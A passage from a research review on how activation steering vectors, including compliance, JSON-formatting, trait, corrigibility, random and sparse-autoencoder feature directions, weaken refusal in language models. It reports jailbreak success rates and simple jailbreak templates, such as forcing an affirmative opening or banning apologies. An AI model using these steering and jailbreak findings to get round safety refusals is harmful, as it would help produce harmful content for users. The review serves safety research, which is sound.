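The jailbreak search already succeeded on most requests without steering, so its success rate had little room to rise. The effect is easier to see in the share of requests on which the search failed. Compliance steering reduced that share from 23% to 5.75% on Llama 2, from 29% to 6.5% on Gemma, and from 29% to 18.75% on Llama 3.

Xiong and colleagues call steering a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks. Compliance steering alone left 84% of direct requests to Llama 2 without a harmful answer, and the search alone left 23%. If the two worked independently, combining them should have left about 19% without a harmful answer. The actual figure was 5.75%, so the combination was considerably more harmful than independence would predict. The same calculation for Gemma gives 22%, against an actual 6.5%.

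For Llama 3, adding the two effects gives 18%, almost exactly what Xiong and colleagues found in their main results, so the effects seem to be additive there. In the second set of Llama 3 runs, the result was 7%, well below the expected 17%. The evidence for a multiplier is therefore good for two models but unsettled for Llama 3.

Two other automated jailbreak methods, tested only on Llama 2 with 50 requests, gave smaller rises in attack success. With one, the success rate rose from 10% without steering to 20% with the compliance vector and 14% with the JSON vector. With the other, it rose from 20% to 34% and 26%, respectively. All four are increases, but the smallest is two extra requests out of 50, so these results add little precision to the estimate of the effect.

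### Why the JSON result is more telling

Xiong and colleagues used only harmless instructions, but they made their compliance vector by finding a direction that separates refusals from helpful replies and reversing it. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that removing a refusal direction makes models answer harmful requests, so it is unsurprising that steering with the reversed direction also weakened safety.

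The experiment still matters for developers, who may think that harmless data guarantees a harmless vector. It provides much less evidence about instruction-following in general, because a vector designed to suppress refusals could weaken safety even if better instruction-following did not.

The JSON vector has no such built-in connection to refusal, so although its effect on HarmBench is smaller, it is better evidence that a vector meant only to control formatting can weaken refusal. The opening-token argument is a plausible explanation. It fits Stolfo and colleagues' finding that an opening brace and the word "json" were among the tokens their JSON vector favoured most in Phi-3.

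It is less clear that the vector itself caused the rise in compliance with harmful requests. A written instruction to answer in JSON might weaken refusal just as much. In that case the cause would be the output format, and a developer who put the instruction in the system prompt would run the same risk without any steering. Sending the harmful requests with a written JSON instruction and no vector would separate the two explanations. Steering with a random vector of the same length would also help, by showing how much of the rise would occur regardless of the vector's direction.

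### Evidence about the mechanism

To see where steering changed the replies, Xiong and colleagues took 125 harmful answers written by a Mistral model and compared the original and steered models' next-token probabilities at each position. They measured the difference between these probability distributions using KL divergence, testing both vectors on Llama 3 and Gemma. The difference was largest over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then quickly levelled off.

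This pattern fits the idea that steering acts on the opening of a reply, but it would also appear under the other main explanation. At the first token of a harmful answer, the original model gives a refusal high probability. Any change that makes it more likely to comply, including steering directly against the refusal direction, will shift its predictions most at that point. A few tokens later, the original and steered models have the same harmful opening as context, and both tend to continue it.

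The opening-token argument predicts that steering only the later tokens would be safer. Xiong and colleagues added the vectors throughout the reply, so their results don't show whether this is true.

Their second piece of evidence is weaker. They claim that steering makes harmful requests look harmless inside the model. To support this, they plotted activations from a late layer of Llama 3 using t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and drew a line between harmful and harmless requests. After compliance steering, 60.8% of the harmful requests fell on the harmless side, and after JSON steering, 58.2% did.

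t-SNE tries to keep similar points together, but it can badly distort the distances and directions between groups. A boundary in the plot need not match any boundary the model uses. Xiong and colleagues themselves describe the plots as qualitative and the line as only illustrative.

The percentages also do not match the model's behaviour. Nearly the same share of requests crossed the line under both vectors, but attack success on Llama 3 was 38.5% with the compliance vector and 20% with the other.

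The comparison is also flawed because the plots set steered harmful requests beside unsteered harmless ones. If steering moves both groups by roughly the same amount, the harmful group can land where the harmless one used to be while the two remain as easy to tell apart as before. Xiong and colleagues had already trained linear classifiers that accurately separated harmful from harmless requests in the full activation space. Applying those classifiers to both groups after steering would test the paper's claim much better than the plots do.

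### Evidence from newer models

The main experiment tested only two vectors, on three models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. In the abstract of the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Xiong and colleagues extend the claim to vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

The closest replications by other groups use corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, modification or shutdown. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) built a corrigibility vector from pairs of multiple-choice answers. On 320 direct HarmBench requests, the vector raised attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from 28.7% to 45%.

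*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested corrigibility vectors on three models, including two Gemma 3 models from 2025. It used 1,073 harmful requests from three public test sets and averaged the results over groups of requests with similar aims so near-duplicates would not dominate. The judge was a Qwen3 model, so the result does not depend on the HarmBench classifier.

| Model | Corrigible answers, before | Corrigible answers, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
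|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 77.1% | 80.3% | 11.4% | 45.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 73.2% | 81.5% | 10.9% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 83.2% | 17.2% | 25.8% |

The figures for corrigible answers measure the average probability the model gave to the corrigible one of two options. On Gemma-3-4B, this rose by about 3 percentage points, while attack success rose by 34. Llama-3.1-8B gained more corrigibility and lost much less safety. Yu and colleagues used the same strength multiplier throughout, so some of the difference may come from how strongly each model responds to it.

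They also trained a second kind of vector directly to make corrigible answers more likely. On Llama-3.1-8B, it instead lowered the probability of those answers to 74.1% on the test questions and still raised attack success to 20.4%, so a vector can evidently make a model less safe even without making it more corrigible.

Corrigibility is still different from following a formatting instruction, and it may be more closely related to refusal than its name suggests. In one example from Aravindan and colleagues, the prompt told a model that it would become a medical diagnosis system and asked it to authorise the change. The unsteered model replied that it could not provide diagnoses, while the steered model said it was ready to help. If many of the questions used to build the vector contrast accepting a request with declining it, the vector would be expected to oppose refusal to some extent. This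 evidence is stronger than the evidence from the compliance vector, which was derived from outright refusals, but weaker than a replication with JSON would be. None of these studies repeats the JSON test on a newer model.

Xiong and colleagues tried their compliance vector on two more models, with 50 requests each. One was a version of Llama 3 with extra training against jailbreaks. With the vector, the success rate of direct requests on this model rose from 0% to 2%, a difference of one request, compared with a rise of 36.5 percentage points in the ordinary version. Under jailbreak search, the specially trained model's rate rose more, from 52% to 70%.

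The other model was gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. Attack success rose from 0% to 6% (0 to 3 of 50) on direct requests and from 62% to 84% (31 to 42 of 50) under jailbreak search. Testing with direct requests alone would have made the problem obvious in the three older models, but in gpt-oss-20b it would have missed the larger increase under jailbreak search.

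## Experiments with unrelated behaviours and random directions

If a vector for JSON can weaken refusal, vectors for behaviours unrelated to following instructions might too. Researchers have tried vectors for personality traits, opinions and single concepts such as "brand identity", as well as random directions. All of these can produce harmful answers, but probably for different reasons.

### Nine traits in six models

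Li and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built vectors for nine traits: sycophancy, openness, self-awareness, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, a preference for short-term reward, willingness to coordinate with other AIs, and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They built each vector by difference-in-means, contrasting multiple-choice answers that showed the trait with answers that showed its opposite, and steered at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

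Each steered model received the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, first as written and then inside two very simple published jailbreak templates. One template required the reply to begin with a given affirmative sentence, and the other banned apologies, disclaimers and common refusal words.

Steering raised attack success by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50, compared with the same model without steering. The average changes across all nine vectors and all strengths, counting a fall the same as a rise, were much smaller.

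| Average change in attack success, in points | Direct request | Dictated opening | Banned apologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 |

On direct requests, a vector usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points, but there were exceptions. In Li and colleagues' opening example, the self-awareness vector raised the rate on Qwen 14B from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak, and to 80% with a simple one.

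Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally raised attack success. In one example, Qwen 14B without steering refused a request about counterfeit money, both when asked directly and under two templates. With the sycophancy vector at full strength, it still refused the direct request but complied under both templates. The threshold model predicts this pattern when the safety margin shrinks. The small effect on direct requests also fits the finding in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* that raising sycophancy barely changed refusal.

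The effects of other traits were harder to predict. Steering toward coordination with other AIs made models safer, and so did steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights. A developer therefore can't tell from a vector's name whether it will weaken refusal, or even whether a vector with a nasty-sounding name will weaken it more than one with a pleasant name.

Reversing the vectors roughly reversed their effects, so traits that raised attack success at a strength of 1.5 tended to lower it at −1.5, and vice versa. In the Qwen models, increasing the strength of the self-awareness vector also made false refusals of harmless requests rarer, while the anti-LGBTQ vector made them much more common. A single shift applied to every request would produce this pattern.

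General damage to the models is a less likely explanation, though the evidence against it is patchy. Li and colleagues tested models steered with three of the vectors on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and concluded that steering preserved their abilities. That holds for the 14B and 32B Qwen models, whose scores moved by at most 3.2 points even though their safety changed a great deal, but Llama 2 lost up to 8.5 points. Gemma scored 22% before steering, below the 25% expected from guessing, so the test could hardly have detected damage.

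### Overlap with refusal as a predictor

Li and colleagues argue that what matters is a vector's geometry and not its meaning. To test this, they extracted a refusal direction for each model by the method of Arditi and colleagues and measured its cosine similarity with each trait vector. They reduced each vector's effect on safety to one number:

slope = (attack success at strength 1.5 − attack success at strength −1.5) / 3

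A vector that takes attack success from 10% at a strength of −1.5 to 70% at 1.5 has a slope of 20 percentage points per unit of strength. For each model, they fitted a straight line relating the slopes to the cosines. If overlap with refusal causes the harm, the line should go down, because the vectors that point most strongly against refusal should raise attack success the most.

It did go down in nearly every case. The first three columns below give the share of the variation in slopes that the cosine accounted for. The last column comes from a separate test, in which Li and colleagues removed each vector's component along the refusal direction before adding the vector.

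| Model | Explained, direct request | Explained, dictated opening | Explained, banned apologies | Average change removed with the refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66% | 2% | 88% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B | 90% | 87% | 94% | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 87% | 64% | 15% |
| Qwen 7B | 92% | 85% | 88% | 20% |
| Qwen 14B | 61% | 91% | 98% | 20% |
| Qwen 32B | 84% | 88% | 91% | 19% |

The paper's main text reports only the dictated-opening results, where the cosine explained at least 85% of the variance in five models and almost none in the smallest, Qwen 3B. That failure is less serious than it looks, because steering changed Qwen 3B's attack success by only 1.4 points on average in that setting, so there was little to predict. The cosine did well in the same model in the other two settings. But in those settings the figure falls below 85% for some larger models, to 61% for Qwen 14B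 on direct requests and 64% for Gemma when the prompt bans apologies.

Each of these lines is fitted to nine points, one for each trait. With so few points, a correlation of −0.93, typical of the larger models, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.70 to −0.99, so the cosine could explain anywhere from about half to nearly all of the variance. The six models are not independent tests, because they share the same nine traits and questions. The cosines also fall into two groups, one for vectors that oppose refusal and one for vectors that support it. A line through two groups can fit very well even if the cosine predicts nothing within either group.

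So the sign of the cosine is probably a good guide to whether a trait vector built this way will make a model more or less safe. It is much less certain that a vector with a cosine of −0.2 will reliably make a model less safe than one with a cosine of −0.1.

Li and colleagues also found that the lines get steeper with model size, with gradients from −37 for Llama 2 7B to −193 for Qwen 32B under the dictated opening, and concluded that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. But on direct requests, the gradients for the four Qwen models are all between −20 and −29, with no clear trend. Also, because a cosine ignores length and the score formula doesn't, longer vectors would produce a steeper line even in a model that was no more sensitive. This is a real possibility, because in a follow-up study two of the same researchers used half the strength on Qwen 14B that they used on smaller models,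 explaining that its activations were larger.

### How a strong predictor can be a partial cause

Removing a vector's component along the refusal direction removed only about 15% to 25% of its effect on harmful answers in the five larger models. For Qwen 14B under the dictated opening, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. This suggests that the vectors also lead to harmful answers by other routes, because removing the component would otherwise have removed the whole effect.

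This measure counts both rises and falls, so part of the reduction came from vectors that still made a model safer, but by less than before. Some of the remaining change is presumably noise, since one changed answer in 100 counts as a point. Noise could account for much of the 1.5-point average in Llama 2, but not for the 17 points in Qwen 14B.

The two results can both be right, because the variance explained measures how well the cosine with one refusal direction predicts which vectors have larger effects, while the removal test measures how much of the effect depends on that direction. Suppose refusal depends on five directions, and each trait vector pushes equally hard along all five, though some vectors push harder overall than others. The cosine with any one direction would then predict the total effect perfectly, but removing that direction would leave four fifths of the effect in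 place.

Li and colleagues suggest that so much might remain because there are several refusal directions, as *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* found, or because later layers rebuild the removed component. In their July 2026 abstract, they attribute the effect to overlap with a refusal "subspace", whereas they had referred to directions in the earlier version. There may also be a common cause, since a vector that makes a model more agreeable in general could both point away from the refusal direction and weaken refusal by other routes, such as the model's opening words.

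The follow-up suggests that more than the standard refusal direction is involved. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on three models, using direct requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

| Average attack success | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
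| With steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| With steering, refusal component removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |

Removing the refusal component undid 13% of the rise in attack success in Qwen 7B, 15% in Llama and 45% in Qwen 14B. In the worst single case on Llama, it didn't help (51.2% before and 51.4% after). When Li and Kasneci instead removed one direction they had found by optimisation, average attack success fell to within a point of the unsteered model's or below it. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from a part of the vector that can be removed, but that part doesn't lie along the direction researchers usually extract.

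### Directions that mean nothing

A random vector has no intended effect, so any harm it does must come from the disturbance itself. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added random vectors to Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and two families of Falcon models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. This raised the rate of harmful answers to the test requests from zero to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

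These figures appear in the revised version of *The Rogue Scalpel* and in its abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The first version, from 2025, gave a range of 2% to 27%, which people still quote.

Korznikov and colleagues added large vectors, with lengths ranging from a quarter to double the average length of the model's activations at that layer. A random vector is almost perpendicular to any activation it is added to, so a vector three quarters as long as the activation makes it 25% longer and turns it by about 37 degrees. A vector twice as long as the activation turns it by about 63 degrees, and most of the result is noise.

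The first experiment tested 1,000 random vectors on a single request about bomb-making. Falcon 3 7B complied with the request for at most 3% of the vectors, and stronger steering brought the rate back down because the replies stopped making sense. Llama 3.1 8B needed stronger steering but reached 18% with vectors at double length, which is above the range in the paper's abstract. Steering in the early and middle layers increased compliance the most, and steering in the late layers increased it much less.

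The tests on the full set of 100 requests used strengths of three quarters of the activation length for Llama 3.1 8B and half for Qwen2.5 7B, because the models still worked properly at those strengths. Llama's MMLU score dropped by less than one point. The average rate of harmful answers was 4.6% for Llama and 3.8% for Qwen. A human check of 100 Llama replies that the automatic judge had marked as harmful confirmed 94 of them, so judging errors would not change these averages much.

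Korznikov and colleagues write that random steering "reliably breaks" safeguards. This is true only in the sense that the rate of harmful answers is consistently above zero. At usable strengths, more than 95% of the combinations of vector and request produced no harmful answer.

### Features with harmless names

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features". Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Developers like these features because they come with readable labels.

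On the bomb-making request, features produced harmful answers 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors did under the same conditions. Over all 100 requests, both produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time. This second comparison puts the features at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers added the random vectors at the middle layer and the features at a somewhat later one, where steering tends to have less effect. The first version of the paper reported a rate 2 to 4 points higher for features, while the revised abstract only describes their potential for harm as "comparable".

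Of 1,000 features, 817 drew a harmful answer to at least one request, but the average was only 4.6 harmful answers per 100 requests. If every feature were equally dangerous, that average would leave at most about 1% of features with no harmful answers, but 18% had none. One feature drew harmful answers to 35 requests. So the direction matters, and some features are much worse than others.

Overlap with the refusal direction does not explain which features are most harmful. The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with that direction, and the most harmful one had 0.005, while chance alone typically gives about 0.016. Overlap does not explain the effect of random vectors either. A typical random vector, scaled to three quarters of the activation's length, shifts the refusal score by only about 1% of the activation's length.

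If a single threshold governed refusal, the model would also be expected to comply first with the same few requests, those with the smallest margins, whichever vector was used. There was some evidence of this. Llama gave harmful answers to 13% of attempts on fraud and deception but only 0.1% on sexual content, and features that worked on the hard categories were slightly more likely to work on the easy ones. Mostly, though, it was hard to predict from a feature's success on one request whether it would break refusal on another. This makes screening difficult, because a developer who sees a model refuse ten harmful requests with a vector applied has learned little about whether it would refuse an eleventh.

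The features' labels did not help identify the harmful ones either. The most harmful features included those for modal verbs that express possibility, offering a list of options, and brand identity. Korznikov and colleagues tested the brand-identity feature through a company's public steering service at its default settings. The model began some replies with a note that it would not really help, or that the scenario was fictional, and then gave the harmful content anyway.

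### Random controls at matched strength

Other researchers have used random directions as a control and found little or no effect. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied whether small models admit ignorance or invent an answer. Pushing activations along a chosen direction turned most invented answers into the openings of refusals, and the opposite push turned refusals mostly into invented answers. Pushes of the same length along three random directions had no effect when they were shorter than the activation. Beyond that length, one of the three partly suppressed refusals.

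This experiment tested refusals of unanswerable questions, and its three random directions are too few to detect an effect that appears in one case out of 25. Even so, it shows how much less efficient it is to push in a random direction than in a relevant one.

*Angular Steering* (2025) describes a method that rotates activations within a chosen plane instead of adding a vector to them. Rotation in a plane chosen for refusal switched models from refusing to complying and back. Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. However, a random rotation changes activations only slightly, because it moves only the part of an activation that lies in the plane, and in 4,096 dimensions a random plane typically contains about 2% of the activation's length. Korznikov and colleagues changed activations by more than 20 times as much, so the two results don't conflict.

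### Side effects beyond refusal

Refusal is only one of the things that steering can disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by five methods. They tried to make the models answer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias, and after each attempt they measured everything else on 17 datasets. Their summary of the side effects is the typical size of the change on the behaviours they were not trying to alter:

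entanglement = √(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

Social behaviours such as sycophancy and a tendency to prolong conversations were among the most affected, with drops of up to 76%. Moral judgments and political views also changed a lot, though not always in the same direction. For example, steering against one kind of hallucination made Gemma's answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Reasoning scores hardly changed, and entanglement stayed below 2%. A developer who checks a steered model only on reasoning tests would therefore be using the tests least likely to reveal side effects.

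The most relevant case for harmful compliance is Llama. When Siu and colleagues steered it to contradict the supplied text less often, it became partly jailbroken, more openly biased and worse at moral judgments. This happened even though they applied the vector only to prompts that resembled the target ones, a restriction that usually limited side effects. In that setting, they also did not use their usual check, which rejects any direction that changes the model's output too much on ordinary prompts. When they steered on every prompt, again without the check, entanglement often more than doubled.

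A vector against hallucination isn't a compliance direction, so this is further evidence that the harm isn't limited to compliance directions. But Siu and colleagues found that successful steering against hallucination usually had few side effects, and that the outcome depended on the combination of method and model.

### Which explanation the results favour

The trait-vector results support the overlap explanation better than the fragility explanation. If any large disturbance broke refusal, reversing a vector should have done similar damage, and there would be no reason for false refusals to rise with some traits and fall with others. But the removal tests are strong evidence against the simplest overlap explanation, in which a single direction accounts for the whole effect. The overlap must be with a broader set of directions, or with something that later layers convert into a signal that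 reduces refusal.

The results with random vectors support the explanation that refusal is fragile, at least when the push is a large fraction of the activation's length. The damage was surprisingly selective, though, since Llama lost almost none of its general knowledge and some features did far more harm than others of the same length. Testing each random vector alongside its reverse would take little compute and would show how much of the effect does not depend on direction.

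None of these experiments isolates the effect of the opening words. One template used by Li and colleagues requires an affirmative opening, but the model can still refuse to write it, and steering may work by making the model comply. The replies that began with a disclaimer and then became harmful are evidence that the opening does not fully determine the rest of the reply, although a disclaimer is not quite a refusal.

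Compliance vectors seem to raise attack success more than most other vectors do. On direct requests, the compliance vector built by Xiong and colleagues raised it by 16 to 36.5 points, and their JSON vector raised it by 11.5 to 18. Trait vectors usually changed it by less than 15 points, in either direction, and random vectors raised it by about 4. The models, test sets and steering strengths all differ, so these gaps are not precise. But compliance vectors, unlike trait vectors, raised attack success in every model tested. If the JSON vector was about as long as the random ones, disturbance alone would account for between a fifth and two fifths of its effect.

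## Measurements of overlap between sycophancy, persona and refusal

Vectors for compliance, JSON formatting and sycophancy can all weaken refusal, so a model might have one general disposition to comply. This disposition would make it give in to users who are wrong, obey formatting rules and answer harmful requests. Developers would then be unlikely to make the model better at following formatting rules without also making it answer more harmful requests.

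Researchers look for a shared disposition by extracting a direction for each behaviour and comparing them. The results mostly count against a single disposition, but behaviours with separate directions can still change together.

### Pressure from a user and pressure from a group

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, make the most explicit case that sycophancy and conformity reflect a shared disposition. They gave 15 models 2,995 knowledge questions and pressured them to choose wrong answers. The pressure came either from one authoritative user, which tests sycophancy, or from three agents who agreed with each other, which tests conformity. Models that gave in more to the user also tended to give in more to the group. One rate accounted for 31% of the variation in the other, a correlation of about 0.56. With only 15 models, the 95% confidence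 interval for the correlation runs from about 0.06 to 0.83, so the link could be strong or almost absent.

Zhang and Chen then compared activations in three of the models and concluded that both kinds of pressure push the activations into a shared "compliance subspace". They based this on two-dimensional plots of the directions in which the activations vary most. They describe the angles between the shifts caused by each pressure as acute but give no cosine values. In InternLM3-8B, pressure from the user moved activations mainly along one axis of the plot and pressure from the group mainly along the other, which looks more like two directions than one.

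The similarity may also come from the prompts. Both kinds of pressure add text that contradicts the right answer, and a model could represent both kinds of text similarly whether or not it gives in. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) extracted directions that separate prompts with pushback from prompts without it. The directions for four styles of pushback had cosine similarities of 0.64 to 0.88, and they attribute much of this overlap to prompt length and format. Zhang and Chen could test this explanation by adding neutral text of the same length. Even if the shared direction is real, it connects two ways of abandoning a correct answer, neither of which involves a harmful request.

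### A compliant persona

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) instructed two models to adopt a compliant persona or its opposite, and took the difference in average activations as the persona direction. They compared this direction with the refusal direction and with an "assistant axis", which contrasts prompts that bring out a chat model's usual assistant character with prompts that disrupt it.

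| Cosine similarity | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.180 | −0.279 |
| Compliant persona and assistant axis | 0.100 | 0.127 |
| Refusal and assistant axis | −0.118 | −0.060 |

The persona direction therefore points partly against the refusal direction. This opposition is 11 to 17 times as large as chance would typically produce, but the two directions are far from exactly opposite. Some of the opposition may come from the prompts, because one of the questions used to build the persona asked for plain facts with no warnings or caveats, and a model told not to be compliant may well decline such a request.

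Steering toward the persona reduced refusals much more than one might expect from the cosines. On 313 harmful requests, Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. The steering also damaged Llama, since Zhong and Li classed 56.2% of its steered replies as degenerate (incoherent or only partly revealing) and 42.2% as real compliance.

A long enough persona vector can lower the refusal score a lot even at a cosine of −0.18, so Zhong and Li can't conclude from the small cosines alone that the vector doesn't work by directly cancelling refusal. A better test would subtract the vector's component along the refusal direction and steer with the rest. Li and Kasneci did this with trait vectors and found that most of the harm usually remained, so Zhong and Li may still be right.

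They also tried to undo the effect by removing the persona direction from the steered activations. Removing it at the same layer where they had just added it brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8%, but this largely cancels the steering. Removing it two layers later is more informative. Refusal then recovered to 85.9%, compared with 1.6% when they removed a random direction there instead. Most of the drop in refusals therefore seems to arise in later layers that respond to the persona component, not at the layer where the two directions overlap.

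### What different jailbreaks have in common

If models had one disposition to comply, different jailbreaks should all act on it. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (*Understanding Jailbreak Success*, 2026) made a vector for each type of jailbreak by subtracting a model's activations on plain harmful requests from its activations on the same requests inside the jailbreak. In four models that were easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different jailbreak types had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. Two control vectors, one for happiness and one for translating requests into Italian (which didn't jailbreak the models), were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors.

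Ball and colleagues then subtracted these vectors while the model answered jailbreak prompts that had all succeeded without steering.

| Average attack success after subtracting | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random vector of the same length | 66% | 57% | 61% | 71% |
| A jailbreak vector | 2% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| A jailbreak vector without its harmfulness component | 48% | 40% | 30% | 7% |

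A vector from one type of jailbreak stopped nearly all attacks of other types, including attacks worded nothing like that jailbreak. This is the best evidence that different routes to harmful compliance share a mechanism. In three of the four models, jailbreaks seem to work partly by making the model represent a request as less harmful. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness component from the vectors in those models, the vectors lost about 30% to 47% of their protective effect. In the fourth model, MPT 7B, the jailbreaks must share something else.

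Making a request look harmless is a much narrower change than making a model generally compliant, because a model could answer a disguised harmful request without becoming more willing to flatter users or follow formatting rules. Ball and colleagues didn't compare their jailbreak vectors with vectors for those behaviours. They also found that how much a jailbreak lowered apparent harmfulness didn't correspond to its success rate, so lower apparent harmfulness can't fully explain why jailbreaks work. Adding their harmfulness vector made models refuse harmless questions, so it may include some of the refusal direction that Zhao and colleagues found to be separate from harmfulness.

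### Sycophancy has several parts

The strongest evidence against one disposition is that sycophancy alone seems to involve several directions. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise for the user. Agreement is sycophantic if the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model answers 5, and genuine if the user believes it is 6 and the model answers 6. Praise can accompany either. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they used only questions that the model got right when the user gave no opinion.

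In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 the cosine was about 0.07. From layer 30 they partly converged again. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in four other models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

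Steering with the vector for one behaviour also changed that behaviour much more than the others. In Qwen3-30B, the vector for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and the other two by at most 1.0. Steering was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B, where the praise vector changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a difference-in-means vector built from mixed examples overlaps with every behaviour in the mixture. For example, the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of 0.71 with each. This could explain why a single sycophancy vector worked for Li and colleagues. A working sycophancy vector is therefore poor evidence that the model has a single sycophancy direction, and the same reasoning applies to a compliance vector.

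How much different kinds of sycophancy overlap depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared factual sycophancy, in which a model accepts a false claim it had corrected, with opinion sycophancy, in which it drops a neutral position and endorses the user's view. The vectors for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B but −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma, either vector could steer either behaviour. In Llama, the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, while the factual vector changed it by only 19. Baez and colleagues also tried using the two vectors separately in Llama, each at its own strength, which lowered opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for one combined vector.

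*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) proposes three modes of sycophancy. The modes produced such similar replies that a classifier reading only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but classification using activations from layer 14 onward was perfect. This shows that the model represents some difference between the three sets of situations, but that difference could partly be in their subject matter.

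Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will give in when its answer is challenged. They asked two small models trivia questions, challenged the answers, and recorded activations just before the second reply. The models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in about 42% and 43% of cases. The best direction predicted these reversals with a score of 0.58 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.55 in Llama-3.2-1B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both scores were below 0.70, the minimum they had set before the experiment for a usable direction. The same method scored 1.000 at detecting whether the prompt contained a challenge, so it can find a direction when there is a clear one.

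Their pilot shows how easily a false direction can appear. With 52 examples and activations of 1,536 numbers, a direction seemed to predict reversals with a score of 0.81, but it scored 0.53 on questions it had not been fitted to. Their final result covers only small models, one position in the conversation and single directions. Larger models may have a usable direction, and Baez and colleagues found directions that separated sycophantic from other replies with scores above 0.9. But they took activations from the end of the conversation, after the model had already agreed or disagreed, which makes the task easier.

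The two small models also differed in which kind of pressure worked better on them. Qwen switched to a wrong answer more often after "Are you sure?" (49.7%) than after an emotional appeal (37.7%), while Llama switched more often after an emotional appeal (52.4%) than after "Are you sure?" (37.8%). If models differed only in how strong a single tendency to give in was, the same kind of pressure should work best on both.

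### Separate directions, shared effects

Steering one behaviour may also change another, even if the model represents them separately. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) asked Llama-3-8B to agree with opposite claims, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats". A model that agrees with both is probably just agreeing with the user. Buchan then steered the model with a vector built from the difference between disagreement and agreement.

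The model's activations for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with facts lay in largely separate subspaces, but the steering vector overlapped equally with both. Before steering, the model showed both kinds of agreement more than 90% of the time. At full strength, the vector cut sycophantic agreement by 89% and agreement with correct factual statements by 14%. For example, the model became less likely to agree that the Earth is round. An ordinary sycophancy test would have missed the drop in factual agreement, because such tests usually include only false claims about factual topics.

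The same could happen with instruction-following and harmful compliance. Even if a model represents them separately, a vector built from the difference between obeying and not obeying could affect both. This explanation fits the evidence better than a single general disposition does, but developers face much the same problem under either one.

### Steering a behaviour and finding its cause

A vector that changes a behaviour need not be what normally produces it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, examined this difference between changing and producing a behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B. They call the distance an activation extends along a direction a coordinate. For refusal, this is the score w·h from the threshold model.

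They first disrupted the connections that help produce the refusal coordinate. On harmful prompts, this lowered the log-odds of a refusal from 4.9 to −9.7. When they restored only the coordinate to its original value and left the rest of the disruption in place, the log-odds rose to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss. Disrupting randomly chosen connections barely lowered refusal.

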